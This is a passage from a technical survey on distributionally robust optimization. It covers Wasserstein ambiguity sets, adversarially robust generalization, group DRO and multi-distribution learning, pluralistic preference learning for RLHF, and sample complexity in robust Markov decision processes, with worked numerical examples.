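Here λ sets the penalty for moving a data point. Each point moves to wherever the loss minus the penalty is highest, so the search over distributions becomes a search over one number, λ, and a separate small problem for each data point. Suppose the loss is 0.1 times the position, and p = 1. If λ is below 0.1, moving further always increases the loss minus the penalty, so the expression is infinite. At λ = 0.1 no move increases it, and the worst case is the average loss plus 0.1ρ. For the four prompts with ρ = 1, the worst case is 0.4, compared with an average loss of 0.3.

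Two examples in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) show where the method fails. Both put all the data at zero. If the loss is 0 at zero and 1 at every positive number, the worst case is 1 for any positive radius, however small. If the loss is the square of the position and p = 1, the worst case is infinite. The adversary can move a share ρ/m of the data to distance m, which keeps the average distance moved at ρ but produces an average loss of ρm, and this grows without limit as m increases. Small Wasserstein sets therefore suit losses that change gradually and grow no faster than distance to the power p.

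The learner must also know the loss at points where it has no data, which reweighting never requires. With labelled data, the usual choice is to forbid the adversary from changing labels or to impose a fixed penalty for changing them. With text, the learner first needs a definition of distance between prompts.

### A ball large enough to contain the truth

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn wanted a certificate, meaning an upper bound that holds with high probability on the true expected loss of the chosen solution. To get one, a developer minimizes the worst-case loss over a ball around the sample and uses the resulting value as the bound. The ball's radius shrinks as data accumulate, so this value is a pessimistic estimate of an average-case target.

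Their proof is that if the ball contains the true distribution, the true expected loss is one of the values over which the adversary maximizes, so it can't exceed the maximum. A theorem by Fournier and Guillin gives the radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with high probability. With n data points in dimension d, this radius is of order n^(-1/d) when d exceeds 2. For d = 10, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data, and cutting it tenfold takes ten billion times as much.

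*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that the rate is essentially optimal for containing the true distribution, so a better containment theorem cannot fix this. A sample of n points leaves large gaps in ten-dimensional space, and the probability in those gaps must be moved to reach the nearest data point. But this lower bound applies to the distance between two distributions, while the certificate concerns the expected loss. The tutorial also notes that containing the true distribution is sufficient for the certificate but not necessary.

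A calculation shows how much the two requirements can differ. Suppose each data point consists of ten independent normal measurements with standard deviation 1, and the loss is a weighted sum of them, with squared weights adding up to 1. An adversary with radius ρ can raise any such loss by exactly ρ. For any choice of weights, the true average loss exceeds the sample average by at most the distance between the true mean and the sample mean. That distance is below 4.28/√n with 95% probability, so a radius of 4.28/√n is enough for all such losses at once.

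| Data points | Radius needed to contain the true distribution | Radius sufficient to bound every loss in the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 1.04 | 0.135 |
| 10,000 | at least 0.83 | 0.043 |
| 1,000,000 | at least 0.52 | 0.0043 |

The middle column gives a lower bound on the average distance from a new draw to the nearest data point, calculated from how much probability can lie close to n points. At 10,000 data points, a ball of radius 0.043 certainly excludes the true distribution, but the worst case over that ball still bounds every loss the developer might use.

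This is because W_1 also equals the largest gap between two distributions' averages over all functions whose slope is at most 1. One such function, the distance to the nearest data point, averages zero on the sample and at least 0.83 on the true distribution when n is 10,000. A ball that contains the true distribution has to be large enough to cover this gap too, although no one would use this function to train a model.

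### Bounding only the losses that matter

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, weakened the containment requirement so that the ball needs to contain only some distribution under which the truly best parameters would be optimal. In linear regression with d predictors, parameters are optimal when d averages, one for each predictor, equal zero. The data have to move only far enough to bring those averages to zero, so for fixed d the required radius falls as n^(-1/2) as n grows without limit.

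They also derive a formula for the size of the penalty in the square-root LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and is exactly a Wasserstein DRO problem. The penalty depends on the number of predictors, d, only through a normal quantile. At 95% confidence, going from 10 predictors to 1,000 raises it by about 44%.

Gao extended the n^(-1/2) radius to finite samples and general losses. With high probability, the true loss of every candidate solution is at most its worst-case loss plus a remainder of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. For p = 1, the theorem requires losses with bounded slope and data whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's. For p = 2, the gradient of the loss must also change gradually, and the condition on the data is stricter. Gao obtains a dimension-free radius only for some families of losses. For a general smooth family with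 d parameters, the radius is about √(d/n).

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, removed the remainder and covered losses with kinks, including those of most neural networks. An earlier paper, *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023), had done this under narrower conditions. Le and Malick work with the dual formula and don't need to measure the distance between the sample and the true distribution. For a given λ, the sample average inside the formula differs from the true one by an error of order n^(-1/2). Raising the radius (measured as a transport cost) by that error divided by λ increases the first term enough to cancel the error. This works only if λ can't be close to zero, because extra radius adds little to the first term when λ is small. Most of the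 new work is showing that λ stays above some positive λ_low.

Le and Malick assume a bounded data space, continuous losses and a family of losses that isn't too rich. They also exclude losses that are constant over the data and require n to exceed a threshold. The constants are large. If the maximum loss, λ_low and the critical radius (the size at which the worst case becomes uninformative) all equal 1, and the measure of the family's richness is √10, the theorem applies only above about ten million samples. Le and Malick say the constants could be improved. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had already called their own radius over-conservative and recommended choosing one by cross-validation instead, testing several radii on held-out data.

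Papers also measure the radius in different units. Le and Malick measure it as a transport cost. When that cost is the squared distance, a radius of n^(-1/2) corresponds to a distance of n^(-1/4), and halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data. Gao measures the radius as a distance even for p = 2, so the same exponent in the two papers can describe balls of very different sizes.

The slow rate still appears in recent work. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) uses containment, and its sample requirement for a radius of ρ grows as ρ^(-d), up to logarithms. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making* (2026) treats the containment radius as the classical baseline and uses data to choose both the centre and the size of the ball. Containment remains the right requirement if a developer wants one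 ball that works for every loss of bounded slope. For a known family of losses with a moderate number of parameters, the requirement for extra data came from the method of proof.

### A penalty on steep losses

For small radii, the adversary's effect reduces to a simple penalty. With p = 1, the worst case is at most the average loss plus ρ times the steepest slope of the loss. The two are equal if the data space is unbounded and the loss attains its steepest slope far from the data. With p = 2, Gao gives

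worst case = average loss + ρ · √( E‖∇ₓ loss‖² ), with an error of at most hρ²,

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the data point, not the model's parameters, and h bounds how fast that gradient changes. The formula follows from a first-order approximation. Moving a point by a small Δ raises its loss by about ∇ₓ loss · Δ. Under a limit on the average squared movement, the adversary does best to move each point in the direction of its gradient, and to move points with steeper gradients further.

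Suppose the data lie at −1 and 1 and the loss is the square of the position. The average loss is 1, the root-mean-square gradient is 2, and h is also 2. At ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.20 and the exact worst case is 1.21. At ρ = 1, the formula gives 3, but the exact worst case is 4. The formula is therefore useful for radii that shrink at order n^(-1/2) but can be poor for a large fixed radius.

This gradient penalty differs from the variance penalty that a small chi-squared set produces, because it favours models whose losses change little when the inputs change slightly. For example, when half the prompts have a loss of 0 and half a loss of 1, the variance is high, but the gradient penalty is zero if the loss is flat around each prompt.

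### When the radius stays fixed

A shrinking radius guards against sampling error but offers less and less protection against a real change in conditions. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of most earlier guarantees in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. They instead fix the radius and bound the excess loss under one particular shifted distribution. The statistical part of their bound falls as n^(-1/2) in any dimension, because they too control average losses rather than the distance between distributions.

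Rare events also change the worst case less here than they did under reweighting. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a new kind of prompt appears with probability 1/n. For each λ, the average in the dual formula changes by at most 1/n, so the worst case also changes by at most 1/n. With the Cressie–Read adversary at k = 1.25, the same prompt could change the worst case by order n^(-1/5). The Wasserstein adversary gains little from the new prompt because it could already move ordinary prompts to the same place.

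The remaining terms in Li, Mao and colleagues' bound don't shrink with more data. One is the distance from the shifted distribution to the edge of the ball, multiplied by L, the steepest slope of any candidate's loss. Another is the robustness penalty, which is how much the adversary can raise the loss of the solution that was best before the shift. A third compares the best achievable losses before and after the shift. If the shift has size 0.3 and L is 1, the first term is 0.3 under ordinary training. A ball of radius 0.3 removes that term but adds a penalty of up to 0.3. The bound improves only if the loss of the solution that was best before the shift has a slope smaller than L.

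Even then, a lower upper bound doesn't prove that robust training does better. In an example from the same paper, all the data lie at z = 1 and the loss is |1 − xz|, where the learner picks x between 0 and 1. The worst-case loss is 1 − x + ρx, so for every radius ρ below 1 the best choice is x = 1, as in ordinary training.

### Small changes to every input

Adversarial robustness in image classification uses a stricter rule for moving data. Every input may move, but no coordinate may change by more than ε. A classifier's *robust error* is the probability that some allowed change makes it mislabel the input. The constant in front of the rate can grow with the dimension under this rule. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that no algorithm can avoid this growth in one model.

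Their model has two classes with means +θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and normal noise in each of d coordinates with a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. About ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, and with fewer than order ε²√d/log d, every method has a robust error close to one half.

A numerical example shows where the extra data requirement comes from. Let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ be 1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 6. The learner uses one labelled example as a template and classifies a new input by multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the products. The signal contributes about 10,000 to this score and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the ordinary error is about 0.3%. But the template is mostly noise, which makes the average absolute value of its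 entries 4.9. An adversary who changes each coordinate of the input by 0.25 can therefore subtract about 12,100 from the score, which raises the robust error to about 72%. Averaging five examples makes the template less noisy, so the adversary can subtract only about 5,700 and the robust error falls below 1%.

The multiple is about five here, even though √d is 100, because ε² is 1/16. With a million coordinates and the same ε, the multiple would be roughly ten times larger.

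The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues give a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes the adversary's changes and removes the need for extra examples. This may help explain why robust training worked better in their experiments on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, than on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy reached about 90% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the model fitted its training set completely even against the adversary, but on new images its robust accuracy was 47% and its ordinary accuracy was 87%.

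Extra data can widen the gap between the errors of robust and ordinary training on unaltered inputs before the gap starts to narrow. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this for similar models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*.

### Paying with unlabelled data

The lower bound is on the number of labelled examples, but the extra examples don't need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved this in the same normal model. The learner fits an ordinary classifier to the few labelled examples, uses it to label a large unlabelled set, and then fits the final classifier to those guessed labels. Wrong guesses mainly shrink the estimated class mean and barely change its direction, which is all the final classifier uses. Averaging over many inputs then removes the noise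 the adversary exploited.

This approach needs only as many labels as ordinary accuracy requires. It needs more inputs than fully labelled robust training by a constant factor, though the constants in the two sufficient conditions differ by a factor of 72. The tradeoff is attractive when each label is a human judgment and raw inputs are easy to obtain.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. Under the strongest attack in their comparison, their method was 62.5% accurate, compared with 57.4% for the best earlier method. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 0% accuracy under attack, so the extra data helped only in combination with a robust objective. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, replacing the labels guessed for the extra images with the true ones added at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required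 for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also found, independently, that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave.

The unlabelled inputs do have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues analyse a mixture in which only a fraction α of the inputs contains any signal about the class. The learner then needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, so it needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If one image in ten is relevant, the unlabelled set has to be a hundred times as large as it would be if every image were relevant.

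## Worst case over groups of people or tasks

The ambiguity sets in the last two sections contain every distribution within some distance of the data. Often a developer can instead list the cases that matter, such as the twenty countries where people will use a model, or coding, medical and legal questions. The worst-case objective is then to find the parameters θ that minimize

max { E_{D_i}[ loss(θ; X) ] : i = 1, …, k },

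where D_i is the distribution of examples from group i. This is *group DRO*. The adversary may mix the groups in any proportions, but the worst mixture for a given model is always a single group, so the target is the loss of the worst-served group. The objective doesn't protect subpopulations that nobody listed, which is what CVaR is for.

### When the dataset is fixed

Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen users compare the same two responses, and 1% of them belong to a minority group. The developer has about 100 answers from the minority, so the Hoeffding margin for the minority's preference is 0.136, compared with 0.014 for everyone else. Giving those 100 answers more weight in training adds no information about the group. Getting the minority's margin down to 0.05 takes 738 answers from the group, which means asking about 73,800 random users. A developer who can choose whom to ask needs only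 738 people from each group, or 1,476 in all.

Better algorithms often can't make up for the missing answers. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) studies a crude remedy, discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size. In the worst case, no algorithm beats this remedy unless the training and test distributions overlap heavily or the algorithm uses known structure in how they differ.

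### Choosing which group to sample next

In *multi-distribution learning*, a learner can request examples from any of k groups. It looks for one model whose worst-group error is within ε of OPT, the lowest worst-group error of any model in the class. If the class has VC dimension d, learning one group takes about d/ε² examples, so drawing that many from every group takes about kd/ε².

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that a learner needs far fewer examples if it chooses which group to sample next as it learns. For a finite class H, it needs about (log|H| + k log(k/δ))/ε² examples, so the number of groups adds to the requirement instead of multiplying it. For infinite classes, their bound had an extra term of kd/ε, and Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the remaining gap as an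 open problem. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, closed the gap up to logarithmic factors. Peng's *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently came close to the same bound.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Examples needed | With d = 1,000, k = 20, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling of every group | kd/ε² | 8,000,000 |
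| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + k)/ε² + kd/ε | 808,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 160,008,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 408,000 |
| Lower bound for every method | (d + k)/ε² | 408,000 |

Protecting twenty groups takes 2% more examples than the 400,000 needed for one. The bound with ε⁴ improves on equal sampling only when there are more than 1/ε² groups, which is 400 here, so it is worse for twenty. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the excess in that bound to an algorithm that drew fresh data at every step, and a better algorithm removed it.

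These figures show how the requirements scale and shouldn't be used to estimate how much data to collect. With the settings Zhang and colleagues give, their algorithm would draw at least 280 trillion examples in this case.

### The game between learner and adversary

The algorithm is a repeated game between a learner and an adversary. In each round, the learner fits the model with the lowest loss on the current mixture of groups. The adversary measures that model's loss on every group, multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The next mixture therefore gives more weight to the groups on which the last model had high loss. After T rounds, the learner outputs one of its T models, chosen at random.

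Some model in the class has a loss of at most OPT on every group, and therefore on every mixture of groups. The learner picks the best model for each mixture, so its average loss over the rounds is also at most OPT, apart from estimation error. The adversary chooses the mixtures with a weighting rule called Hedge. Over about log(k)/ε² rounds, Hedge guarantees that the learner's average loss is at most ε below what it would have been if all the weight had been on the hardest group from the start. The average loss of the T models on that group is therefore at most about OPT + ε.

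The number of examples is a sum because fitting and testing need different amounts of data. Fitting a model to a mixture takes about d/ε² examples in total, however many groups the mixture contains. Testing a fixed model takes only about 1/ε² examples per group, or k/ε² in total.

The difficult part is keeping to these amounts over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues maintain one growing dataset for fitting and add to it only when some group's weight has at least doubled. They prove that the groups' peak weights add up to no more than a power of a logarithm, so the dataset stays almost as small as it would for a single mixture. For testing, each round uses only about k fresh examples, and the noise averages out across rounds.

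The matching lower bound has two parts. First, a single group can be as hard to learn as the class allows, which takes d/ε² examples. Second, suppose each group compares a single pair of responses that no other group sees, and its members prefer one of them with probability 0.5 + ε. A learner that gets the direction wrong in any group has an excess error of 2ε there. Each direction takes about 1/ε² answers to determine, and answers from one group don't help with another, so the total is at least of order k/ε².

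The low requirement holds only if the learner can choose randomly among models. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to one deterministic model from the class needs about kd/ε² examples on some problems, which is the earlier figure of 8 million. A majority vote of the models is deterministic, but Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao guarantee only that its error is at most 2·OPT + ε. If OPT is 20% and ε is 5%, that bound is 45%. When the loss is convex in the parameters, averaging the parameters gives one deterministic model with no such penalty.

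Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also adapted their method to neural networks by drawing more training examples from groups on which the network performed badly. Standard group DRO draws equally from all groups and reweights the losses. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the new method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 88.9% under standard settings. But stronger regularization alone brought the standard method to 86.7%. On one text dataset with early stopping, the new method did worse than the standard one, at 43.1% compared with 77.7%. These experiments all used fixed datasets, so they don't measure savings in data collection.

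### How many rounds of collection

A developer who must fix all the sample sizes in advance can't, in general, avoid the factor of k. One group may be as hard as the class allows while the others are trivial, and the developer may have sampled that group least. Every group therefore needs about d/ε² examples.

A few rounds of collection recover much of the saving. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) uses a construction like the following. Of 100 unrelated task types, one takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each and the rest take 10 each, but the developer doesn't know which is which. In a single round, the developer has to collect 1,000 examples of every type, or 100,000 in total. With two rounds, the developer can collect 100 of each type, then 1,000 more of the one that is still unlearned, for a total of about 11,000. With three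 rounds, the developer can collect 10 of each type, then 100 of each of the eleven still unlearned, then 1,000 of the last one, for a total of about 3,100.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao prove that when some model makes no errors on any group, collecting data in r rounds multiplies the amount needed by a factor between k^(1/r) and k^(2/r), ignoring logarithmic factors. Without an error-free model, earlier algorithms with the best sample size needed about log(k)/ε² rounds, which is 1,200 in the running example. Their algorithm reduces this to about √k rounds, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of rounds matters for human feedback because each one requires going back to the annotators.

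### When the data don't show who disagrees

The 2% figure assumes that the developer knows which group each example came from and that one model can serve everyone. Preference data often don't record the group. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population assigns responses A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. Every pair splits evenly in the pooled comparisons, so no amount of such data would identify B as the compromise. With group labels, the developer can learn the two reward functions separately and see that B gives everyone ½, while A or C gives half the population 0.

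In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version, a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a group with distinctive preferences. Collecting more comparisons doesn't lower the bound. They propose learning several reward models without group labels. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats. It then trains the policy at each step on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

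In Chakraborty and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size and 42% when the ratio was 10 to 1, which is worse than guessing. With 60 annotators split evenly, the clustering step assigned all of them to the correct group by the fourth iteration. The resulting policy beat the base model 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60% by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model on evenly split data beat it 56% and 52% of the time. These tests used 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The experiment also didn't measure how many comparisons the method needs.

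Clustering also requires several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them. If each person answers once and 60% of the answers favour A, everyone may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose it. Asking each person twice distinguishes the two cases, because people would repeat their answer 52% of the time in the first and every time in the second. According to *MixDPO* (2026), the widely used Anthropic HH dataset came from about 115 annotators but doesn't record who annotated each sample, so clustering can't be run on it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) cites a result by Chidambaram and colleagues that identifying hidden differences can require richer feedback than binary choices.

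Missing labels do less harm when the target is average utility. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that ordinary RLHF is then within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, as long as the compared responses come from the reference policy.

### When groups need different answers

A model that is told which group the user belongs to can give each group a different answer. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the group's name to the prompt and minimize the worst group's DPO loss using multiplicative weights, as the adversary does in the game above. They prove that the training error falls as T^(-1/2), where T is the number of optimization steps on a fixed dataset. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the number of comparisons needed.

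Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of the method on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. The method improved the worst group's loss and accuracy. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, the two with the worst results were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India and China. Ramesh and colleagues attribute these low scores to the base model, which already ranked responses poorly for those two groups. They also report little advantage over ordinary training when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

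Letting the answers differ between groups can make the class of models more complex. If each of the 20 groups needs its own model of dimension 1,000 and the groups have nothing in common, the combined class has dimension 20,000. The formula (d + k)/ε² then gives 8,008,000 examples, so the number of examples is again multiplied by about k, even with labels and on-demand sampling.

Real groups usually agree about a lot, which reduces the data needed. Suppose each group's reward is a weighted mix of K shared traits, and each trait is a vector of d weights. With K = 5 and d = 1,000, twenty groups have 5,100 parameters in total instead of 20,000. Once the traits are known, a new annotator adds only K weights, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes as learnable from very few comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses the same design.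 If preferences don't fit the shared structure exactly, some error remains, and *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) includes a separate bias term for it.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, compared reward models built on shared traits with the separate reward models of MaxMin-RLHF, using simulated majorities and minorities. For film reviews with a 1% minority, the minority's average score was 0.687 with shared traits and 0.590 without. Training on the true rewards gave 0.808. On school mathematics problems, sharing helped when the minority was 10% of the data or less (0.293 against 0.194 at 10%) but hurt at 20% (0.270 against 0.296). This pattern is expected if sharing reduces noise but adds bias, since a group with enough data of its own gains little from the other groups' data.

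Their theory is less convincing. One lemma bounds every group's reward error using only the total number of comparisons. This bound can't hold in general, because a group that supplied no comparisons could have any weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues also give what they describe as the first sample-complexity guarantee for the MaxMin objective. It contains the usual term of order 1/ε² and another of order 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the others. Halving Δ multiplies the second term by about 16. They call this term the price of the MaxMin objective, because the learner needs these additional samples to identify the right group.

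The learner doesn't need to identify the group with the lowest value, however. If its estimate of every group's value is within ε of the truth for every policy, then the lowest estimate is within ε of the lowest true value, even if it belongs to the wrong group. Maximizing the lowest estimate therefore loses at most 2ε. The extra term is an artifact of the proof. When two groups have identical preferences, for example, Δ is zero and the bound is infinite, but the problem is no harder than learning from a single group.

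## Worst case over environment dynamics

In the previous sections, a model made one decision at a time, such as giving a response or a label, and its choice did not affect the next example. In a task with several steps, each action also affects the next situation. A worst-case objective for such tasks assumes an adversary can change how the environment reacts at every step. This can reduce the data needed or increase it a hundredfold, depending on which divergence limits the adversary.

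### Judging a policy by its worst environment

The standard model of a multi-step task is a *Markov decision process* with S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy's value is at most 100.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing once it has broken. If it breaks with probability x at each step and nobody can repair it, its value is 1/(1 − γ(1−x)), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and x = 1/10,000, this is 99.0.

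In a *robust Markov decision process*, the data come from nominal transition probabilities. For each state and action, the adversary can replace the nominal distribution with any other within radius ρ of it. A policy's robust value is its value under the worst of these replacements, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest robust value. Because the adversary acts at every step, even a moderate radius can greatly reduce the value. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, the adversary raises the machine's chance of breaking to 20% per step, and the machine's value falls from 99.0 to 4.8.

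Let Q(s, a) be the robust value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min { Σ P′(s′) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) : P′ within ρ of P(·|s, a) },

where the sum runs over next states s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. The equation relies on the adversary choosing separately for each state and action, so it wouldn't hold if the adversary had to make one consistent change to the whole environment. To solve it, a planner starts with Q = 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, which shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ each time.

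Most of the results below assume a simulator of the nominal environment. The learner draws N next states for every combination of state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from their frequencies, and solves the Bellman equation with those estimates. The samples here are observed next states, not human judgments. When ρ is zero, this method needs about

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples in total to find a policy within ε of the best one from every starting state. As the opening section explained, no method can do better. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible value, it comes to a million samples per state-action pair. These figures, like the others in this section, leave out constants and logarithms unless the text says otherwise.

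### Total variation and chi-squared

Until 2023, nobody knew whether robustness made this problem harder or easier. Every known upper bound for the robust problem was above the ordinary requirement, and every known lower bound was at or below it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the answer differs between total variation and chi-squared. For total variation, the robust problem needs

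SA / ((1−γ)²ε²) · min( 1/(1−γ), 1/ρ )

samples. This is never more than the ordinary requirement, and it falls as ρ grows beyond 1−γ. For chi-squared with ρ near 1, the requirement is SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²). Shi and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in both cases.

| Objective | Samples per state-action pair at γ = 0.99, ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 50,000 |
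| Chi-squared, ρ = 1 | 100,000,000 |

Total variation therefore needs 20 times fewer samples than the ordinary problem, and chi-squared needs 100 times more. (Their chi-squared divergence has no factor of ½, so ρ = 1 here is the same set as ρ = 0.5 in the section on reweighted data.)

The machine example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the developer uses N observed steps to estimate the machine's chance of breaking, then computes the machine's value from that estimate.

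| Objective | Chance of breaking after the adversary's change | Value | Observed steps needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01% | 99.0 | 9,400 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 20.01% | 4.8 | 1 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 1 | 1.01% | 50.0 | 1,600,000 |

Under total variation, the adversary adds 20 percentage points to the chance of breaking, so it hardly matters whether the original chance was 0.01% or 0.02%. Under chi-squared, the adversary adds roughly the square root of the original chance. An event expected once in 10,000 steps, which a planner with an effective horizon of 100 could almost ignore, becomes one expected about once in 100 steps. Doubling the original chance to 0.02% would lower the chi-squared value from 50 to 41 but the ordinary value by only 1. The ratios in this table are more extreme than the general ones because the hardest problem is different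 for each objective.

### Why total variation needs less data

Under total variation, the amount of data needed is unlimited only when the adversary is restricted to outcomes that the data distribution produces (see the section on reweighted data). Shi and colleagues' adversary can move probability to any state, so with ρ = 0.2 even a machine that never breaks would break 20% of the time in the worst case.

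This also limits how much the values of different states can differ. From any state, the adversary can take probability ρ away from the other outcomes and move it to the worst state. Applying the Bellman equation to the best state gives

max V ≤ 1 + γ[ (1−ρ) max V + ρ min V ],

and therefore

max V − min V ≤ 1 / (1 − γ + γρ).

For γ = 0.99, the largest possible difference is 100 without an adversary and 4.8 when ρ is 0.2. Sampling errors matter less when the range of values is smaller, because mistaking one next state for another changes the estimate less. Shi and colleagues show that with N samples for each state and action, the errors accumulated over the horizon are of order √(range/N)/(1−γ). Setting this equal to ε gives N = range/((1−γ)²ε²). A range of 1/(1−γ) gives the ordinary requirement, and a range of 1/ρ gives the lower one.

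An error of ε = 1 is small compared with how much values can differ between policies, even though the values of different states under the same policy differ by at most 4.8. Suppose a working machine never breaks under the nominal probabilities, and the developer can choose between two ways of repairing a broken one. One always succeeds at the next step, and the other succeeds 20% of the time. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary lowers these chances to 80% and zero. A broken machine is then worth 79 with the first repair and nothing with the second.

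Earlier upper bounds were far too high. For total variation, the best was S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which Panaganti and Kalathil proved in 2022. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, this is two million times the requirement Shi and colleagues established. Both results apply to the same method, estimating the transition probabilities and then planning, so the excess came from the earlier proof.

Q-learning also needs fewer samples under the total-variation objective. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that treats some of the best observed next states as if they were the worst state. With a simulator, it needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε² · max(1−γ, ρ)) samples. At γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 1, this is 5 million per state-action pair, compared with 100 million for ordinary Q-learning. Both figures are 100 times what estimating and then planning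 needs for the same objective. Shi and colleagues' lower bound for total variation is low enough that this extra factor of 1/(1−γ) could come from the proof rather than the algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning can't avoid the factor, and Jiao and Li think the same is true of robust Q-learning, but they don't prove it.

Their version has two practical advantages. It stores one number per state-action pair, or 10,000 numbers for 1,000 states and 10 actions, whereas a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries. It also learns from one continuous run of the environment, in which case 1/μ replaces SA in the main term, where μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair.

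Yang and colleagues published an algorithm for chi-squared in 2023 that also learns from a single run, but Jiao and Li report that its error bound shrinks only as n^(-1/3). Estimating and then planning reaches n^(-1/2) with a simulator, so the chi-squared objective alone can't explain the slower rate. It could come from the algorithm, its proof or the difficulty of learning from a single run.

### Why chi-squared needs more

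The hardest problems for chi-squared combine the noise of a coin toss with the consequences of a rare event. Suppose again that a working machine never breaks, and that the developer must choose between two repairs, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 51% of the time. In the ordinary problem the choice hardly matters, because either repair soon works. A broken machine is worth 98.02 with the first repair and 98.06 with the second.

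A chi-squared adversary with ρ = 1 lowers a success probability of p to p − √(p(1−p)), or to zero if this is negative. It lowers 50% to zero and 51% to 1.01%. Under this adversary, a broken machine given the 50% repair stays broken forever and is worth nothing, while one given the 51% repair is back at work after about 100 steps on average and is worth 50. To avoid losing half the possible value, the learner has to distinguish 50% from 51%, which takes on the order of 10,000 trials of each repair.

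In the ordinary problem, such a small difference matters this much only when the success probabilities are around 1%. Estimates of small probabilities are less noisy, since a single trial has a standard deviation of 0.1 when the probability is 1%, compared with 0.5 when it is 50%. A total-variation adversary with ρ = 0.5 would also lower the two repairs' success probabilities to zero and 1%. But it would break the working machine half the time too, so the better repair would have a value of only 1.9.

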